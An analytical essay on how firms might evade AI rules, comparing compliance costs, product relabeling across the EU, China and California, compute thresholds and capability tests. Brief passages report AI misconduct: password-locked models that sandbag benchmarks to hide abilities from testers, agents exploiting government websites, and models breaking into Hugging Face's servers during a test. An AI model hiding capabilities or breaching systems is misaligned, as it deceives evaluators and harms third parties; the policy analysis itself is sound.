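Evading a rule saves the cost of complying with it. Published estimates of that cost vary widely, partly because much of it is fixed. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 or add up to 17 percent to development costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) draws on the European Commission's 2021 assessment, which put a high-risk system's technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality-management system at about €330,000. These costs are a much heavier burden for a start-up than for a large company.

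The cost figures are also uncertain. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, looks at California's rule that businesses must assess the risks of some uses of personal data. The state's economists expected this to take 120 hours in the first year. AEI asked AI models to act as compliance officers and got estimates of 400 to 580 hours from Claude and Grok. At $100 an hour, the economists' estimate comes to $12,000 and the models' to between $40,000 and $58,000. The models' estimates aren't obviously better, but the gap is large enough to change a small firm's decision about whether to comply.

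Compliance may also get cheaper, which would reduce the savings from evasion. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents.

Writing a new brochure costs very little, reinterpreting the rule requires a legal memo, and redesigning the product requires engineers.

Relabeling a product takes away little of its value unless customers can no longer find it. Redesigning it can take away much more. Nvidia's H20, for example, has 85 percent less computing speed than the H100.

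The chance of detection is the chance that an authority notices the evasion and can prove it. In New York City, three quarters of test calls about hiring tools never reached the department in charge, so the chance there was probably small.

Regulators rarely start with the maximum fine, so it is usually the wrong number to use for the cost of evasion. For some companies, the penalty that matters most is an order to stop the service. A company that gets caught also has to comply from then on, so evasion mostly saved it the cost of complying sooner.

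The condition leaves out managers who would obey the law regardless, and companies that misclassify a product by mistake.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €500 million has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and built a chatbot on it. It could sell the chatbot as a study tutor, a companion or a hiring screener.

| Sold as | EU | China | California |
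|---|---|---|---|
| Study tutor | High-risk if schools are meant to mark work with it, otherwise probably not | Outside the companion rules, unless it offers sustained emotional interaction | A companion chatbot if it can meet a user's social needs |
| Companion | Not on the high-risk list, but must tell users that it is an AI | Covered by the companion rules | A companion chatbot |
| Hiring screener | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Outside the companion rules | Covered by the employment rules, and by the privacy rules if it replaces human judgment |
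| *The model, under any description* | Presumed to pose systemic risk, at three times the threshold | Filed with the regulator before the public can use it | Not a frontier model, at 30 percent of the threshold |

Relabeling a companion chatbot as a tutor matters most in the EU, where the new description can move it in or out of the high-risk category. In China, relabeling helps only if the chatbot's behavior matches the new description. In California, the new label does nothing by itself, because the law's exclusions don't mention tutoring.

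Relabeling barely changes the last row. If the company renames the chatbot, the EU will still count 3 × 10^25 operations. In China, a screener that only employers' own staff use might not count as a service to the public, and would then be exempt from the filing. California's frontier law doesn't cover the model, whatever the company calls it.

Yew and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a company could also present an education product as general-purpose AI that happens to be useful in schools, since EU rules are lighter for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. The Commission's draft guidelines would largely defeat this, because they count high-risk uses as intended unless the provider consistently excludes them. The company would then have to meet the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

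They also describe "human veneers", in which a company puts a person between the AI and the outcome and argues that the software no longer acts autonomously. This tactic also looks weak for the hiring screener, because on the Commission's reading, giving a person the final say doesn't by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category.

### Putting numbers on each move

The company's figures below are invented for illustration. The legal maximums are real.

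Once the EU rules take effect, the company selling the hiring screener could rename it an office assistant and ban hiring in the terms of service, while its salespeople quietly keep showing it to recruiters. This would save €400,000 in compliance costs, but the company would spend €20,000 on new paperwork and lose €150,000 in profit because it couldn't advertise to recruiters. That leaves a gain of €230,000 before subtracting the expected penalty.

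If this company expects its maximum fine of €15 million, evasion stops being profitable once the chance of detection passes about 1.5 percent (230,000 / 15,000,000). If it expects a fine of €1 million, the chance has to pass 23 percent. A small vendor with the same costs and €40 million in turnover can be fined at most €1.2 million, so its threshold is 19 percent. A national authority would need a serious inspection program to reach either of the two higher detection rates.

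Yew and colleagues compare the cost of compliance with a much larger fine, €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. That is the maximum fine for practices the AI Act bans outright, so it wouldn't apply to a mislabeled hiring tool.

Suppose the company in China saves 2 million yuan by calling its AI companion a tutor. The change costs 100,000 yuan, and the company loses no customers because the chatbot still flirts with them. The companion rules' own fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, so the company would come out 1.7 million yuan ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

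But the regulator can also order the company to stop the service. If that would cost the company 30 million yuan in profit, evasion becomes unprofitable when the chance of detection reaches about 6 percent. Officials can reach that level fairly easily for a popular app, since they can check it by opening it. For a little-known app, both the chance of detection and the lost profit are smaller.

In California, relabeling the companion as a tutor saves the company nothing, because it would still have to make the disclosures and maintain the protocol for suicidal users. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so the company's potential liability grows with the number of people it harms.

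To escape the EU presumption, the company has to cut its model's training compute from 3 × 10^25 operations to below 10^25. By Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates, the best distillation among models of equal quality would leave it at 1.2 × 10^25, still over the threshold. Their most optimistic figure for model expansion would bring it to 7.2 × 10^24, and a tenfold saving from reusing another model would bring it to 3 × 10^24.

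The saving is small by comparison. The Future Society estimated that compliance costs 0.42 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^25 operations and 0.22 percent at 2.15 × 10^25. Extending its method to 3 × 10^25 gives a compliance cost of roughly €1.1 million on an investment of about €620 million, or less than 0.2 percent. If a weaker model reduced the company's turnover by only 1 percent, the company would lose €5 million to save €1.1 million.

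That estimate comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules, and is based on a European Parliament draft, not the final Act. It counted evaluations, documentation and quality management but not delay. This company's turnover is about €42 million a month, so a one-month launch delay could easily cost more than all the compliance work it counted. A developer that feared delay would have a much stronger reason to stay under the threshold.

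The condition is uninformative if the company was going to distill its model anyway to make it cheaper to run. The law then adds no cost of change and no lost value, and the company leaves the category without having evaded anything.

### The triggers compared

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's later legislation, observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set sharp boundaries. Every trigger therefore misclassifies some cases near its boundary. Triggers differ in which cases they misclassify and in how much a company has to give up to cross the boundary.

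| Trigger | What decides coverage | Cheapest exit | Who can detect it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose (EU high-risk list) | The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents | Rewriting the description | An authority that compares the documents, or a customer who saw the sales pitch | Misses products that customers put to a listed use |
| Type of service (China, companion laws) | How the product behaves | Claiming an excluded type, or moving to an app nobody checks | Anyone who uses the app for long enough | Drives out lawful products near the line, and misses tools that become companions |
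| Influence on a decision (US hiring rules) | How much weight people give the software | Saying that a person decides | Almost nobody outside the company | A narrow test misses most tools, and a broad one catches trivial ones |
| Training compute (EU, US states) | The operations that went into the model | Distilling or reusing a stronger model | A cloud provider, partly | Misses cheap, capable models and catches large, outdated ones |
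| Capability tests (US executive order, EU designation) | Scores on chosen tasks | Not testing, or testing badly | Outside testers with full access | Misses abilities nobody tested for |
| Company size (part of the US state laws) | Revenue or spending | Moving the laboratory into a separate firm | An auditor | Misses small firms that copy large ones |

To evade a capability test, a developer could go beyond testing poorly and build a model that hides what it can do. Yew and colleagues describe research in which a model performs poorly on a benchmark unless the prompt contains a password. They compare this to the "defeat devices" that cut emissions from Volkswagen's cars during official tests. Such a model is hard to catch because the tester has to know that a password exists, but using one this way would plainly be fraud. Reporting the lower of two honest benchmark scores is safer for the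 developer and probably more common.

A compute threshold is better compared to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. When those rules began, some producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead of genetic engineering. They got crops with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover, because the rules depended on how producers made the seed. A compute threshold also depends on how developers make a model, and distillation is a different way to make a similar one.

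### The case for regulating use

The chatbot in the example harms nobody by explaining photosynthesis, but if the same model wrongly rejects a job applicant, that person loses a chance at the job. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares AI models to vehicles. A careful driver in a large pickup truck at 10 mph is less dangerous than an inexperienced teenager in a small Fiat at 90 mph. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive setting can do more damage than a huge one that is never used outside the laboratory.

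The comparison may help Frazier and Reddie less than they think, because road law regulates vehicles as well as driving. Heavy trucks require a special licence however carefully anyone drives them. Frazier and Reddie's own remedy isn't purely about use either. They want developers to disclose what data they trained a model on, so that an industry body or a government center can rate which settings it suits. The scheme would be voluntary at first, so a developer could avoid it by declining.

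Regulators can also observe use directly. A hiring tool leaves logs and rejected applicants, and an AI companion leaves conversations. Tests before release can't supply this evidence. A Fortune article (2026) argues that such tests would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. It favors continuous evaluation in the real world, which it compares to the regulation of driving and medicine. The comparison is awkward because drivers and doctors also have to pass an exam before they start.

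Anyone can also copy and run a model once its developer publishes it, and duties on the developer do little about a clinic or an employer that downloads it. A law on hiring applies to that employer wherever the model came from, even if it is a distilled model that cost $1 million to train, which escapes both compute thresholds and company triggers.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), who built DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies, conclude in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that hard guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible. They would put guardrails around its use and consequences instead. They open with Anthropic's report in October that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites.

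That example supports them on guarantees but not on purpose-based rules. Nobody declares breaking into a government website as a product's purpose, and a law that classified those agents by their assigned jobs could easily have put them in a lightly regulated category. Liability for the consequences would have covered those agents.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that many use-based regimes are preemptive in practice. They add procedures in advance to discourage harm, on top of laws that already prohibit much of it. These regimes are the easiest to evade because they depend on categories, and a company can argue that its product falls outside them. A law against the harm itself doesn't have that problem. An employer whose software illegally discriminates has broken the law whether it called the software a ranker, a formatter or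 "talent insights". But somebody still has to discover the discrimination, and advance requirements such as New York's audits exist largely because rejected applicants can't discover it themselves.

### The case for regulating capability

Liability after the fact is little use if the harm is a pandemic. Some dangers arise before anyone has a use to declare. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, when at least one of them had no customers, advertising or intended purpose in the AI Act's sense. Terms of service also won't restrain someone who steals a model.

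Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls such dangers "anticipated" risks, meaning harms from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon develop. Like Heim and Koessler, it proposes using compute only to choose which models to test. It argues that without a threshold, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests on models that plainly can't do anything terrible.

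The essay says that asking a model about bioweapons yields little more than a web search would. That claim is out of date, as OpenAI now routinely treats its models as High risk in biology. The change supports the essay's main argument, because the abilities did appear first in the largest developers' models. It also raises the question of what to do when small models gain the same abilities, which the essay deliberately sets aside.

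The other advantage is that renaming a model doesn't change its training run. Transformer calls it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions on a model and then lie to the government about it. In the worked example, saving about €1.1 million in compliance costs isn't worth risking a €15 million fine unless the company is confident that nobody will find out.

A developer that understates its computing power might have some grounds for confidence that it won't be caught. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers. A cloud company's records could confirm a developer's count, but neither law requires the company to produce them routinely. Yew and colleagues add that training spread over many devices is hard to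 measure, which gives a developer a plausible excuse for not knowing its total. None of this applies to a developer that lawfully stays below the threshold.

### Disagreements about facts and about harms

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to decide which harm a rule is meant to address before designing it. Doing so reduces much of the disagreement between the two camps, because they have different harms in mind. Frazier and Reddie worry about bias, unreliable answers, disinformation and misuse by ordinary users, while Transformer focuses on bioweapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

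Supporters of each kind of rule concede that the other suits some cases. Transformer says compute thresholds are poorly suited to racial bias and fake sexual images. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute may be a rough proxy for capability in areas such as synthetic biology, and would let it trigger closer scrutiny. Others want both kinds of rule. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, recommends rules for frontier systems that complement rules on use. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, says managing risk in the industries that apply AI is "as important" as managing it at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate the company, would keep the other two approaches in a smaller role.

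What remains is a set of factual disputes, and some of them are answerable.

Sources disagree about whether compute still tracks ability. Frazier and Reddie cite DeepSeek as evidence that smaller models can match larger ones, while Transformer says that the leading language models have consistently used the most compute. Both can be right if smaller models match the largest ones a year or two later. Compute would then be a decent guide to where a new danger will first appear, but not to how many models will have it later.

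Firms have a strong reason to evade a rule if compliance adds up to 17 percent of a product's development cost, and almost none if it adds up to 0.2 percent. Those figures describe different products, and both may be roughly right. If so, small vendors of hiring tools have more reason to evade than frontier developers do. Evasion also costs the small vendors less. Regulators could collect better data by asking firms what they spent.

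The dispute over testing is harder to settle. As Fortune argues, nobody can anticipate every task and tool, but imperfect tests can still be worth having. How many dangerous abilities they miss is an empirical question, answered mostly through failures.

Neither kind of rule fits the companion well. It does harm in use, but in private conversations that regulators rarely see. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to manage risks from weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI systems and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign to show that they are following the AI Act, covers weapons, hacking, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". So if the developer in the example has signed the Code, it has to consider manipulation because its model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A rival could build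 a companion on a model trained with a tenth as many operations and have no such duty, though a lonely user might become just as attached to it.
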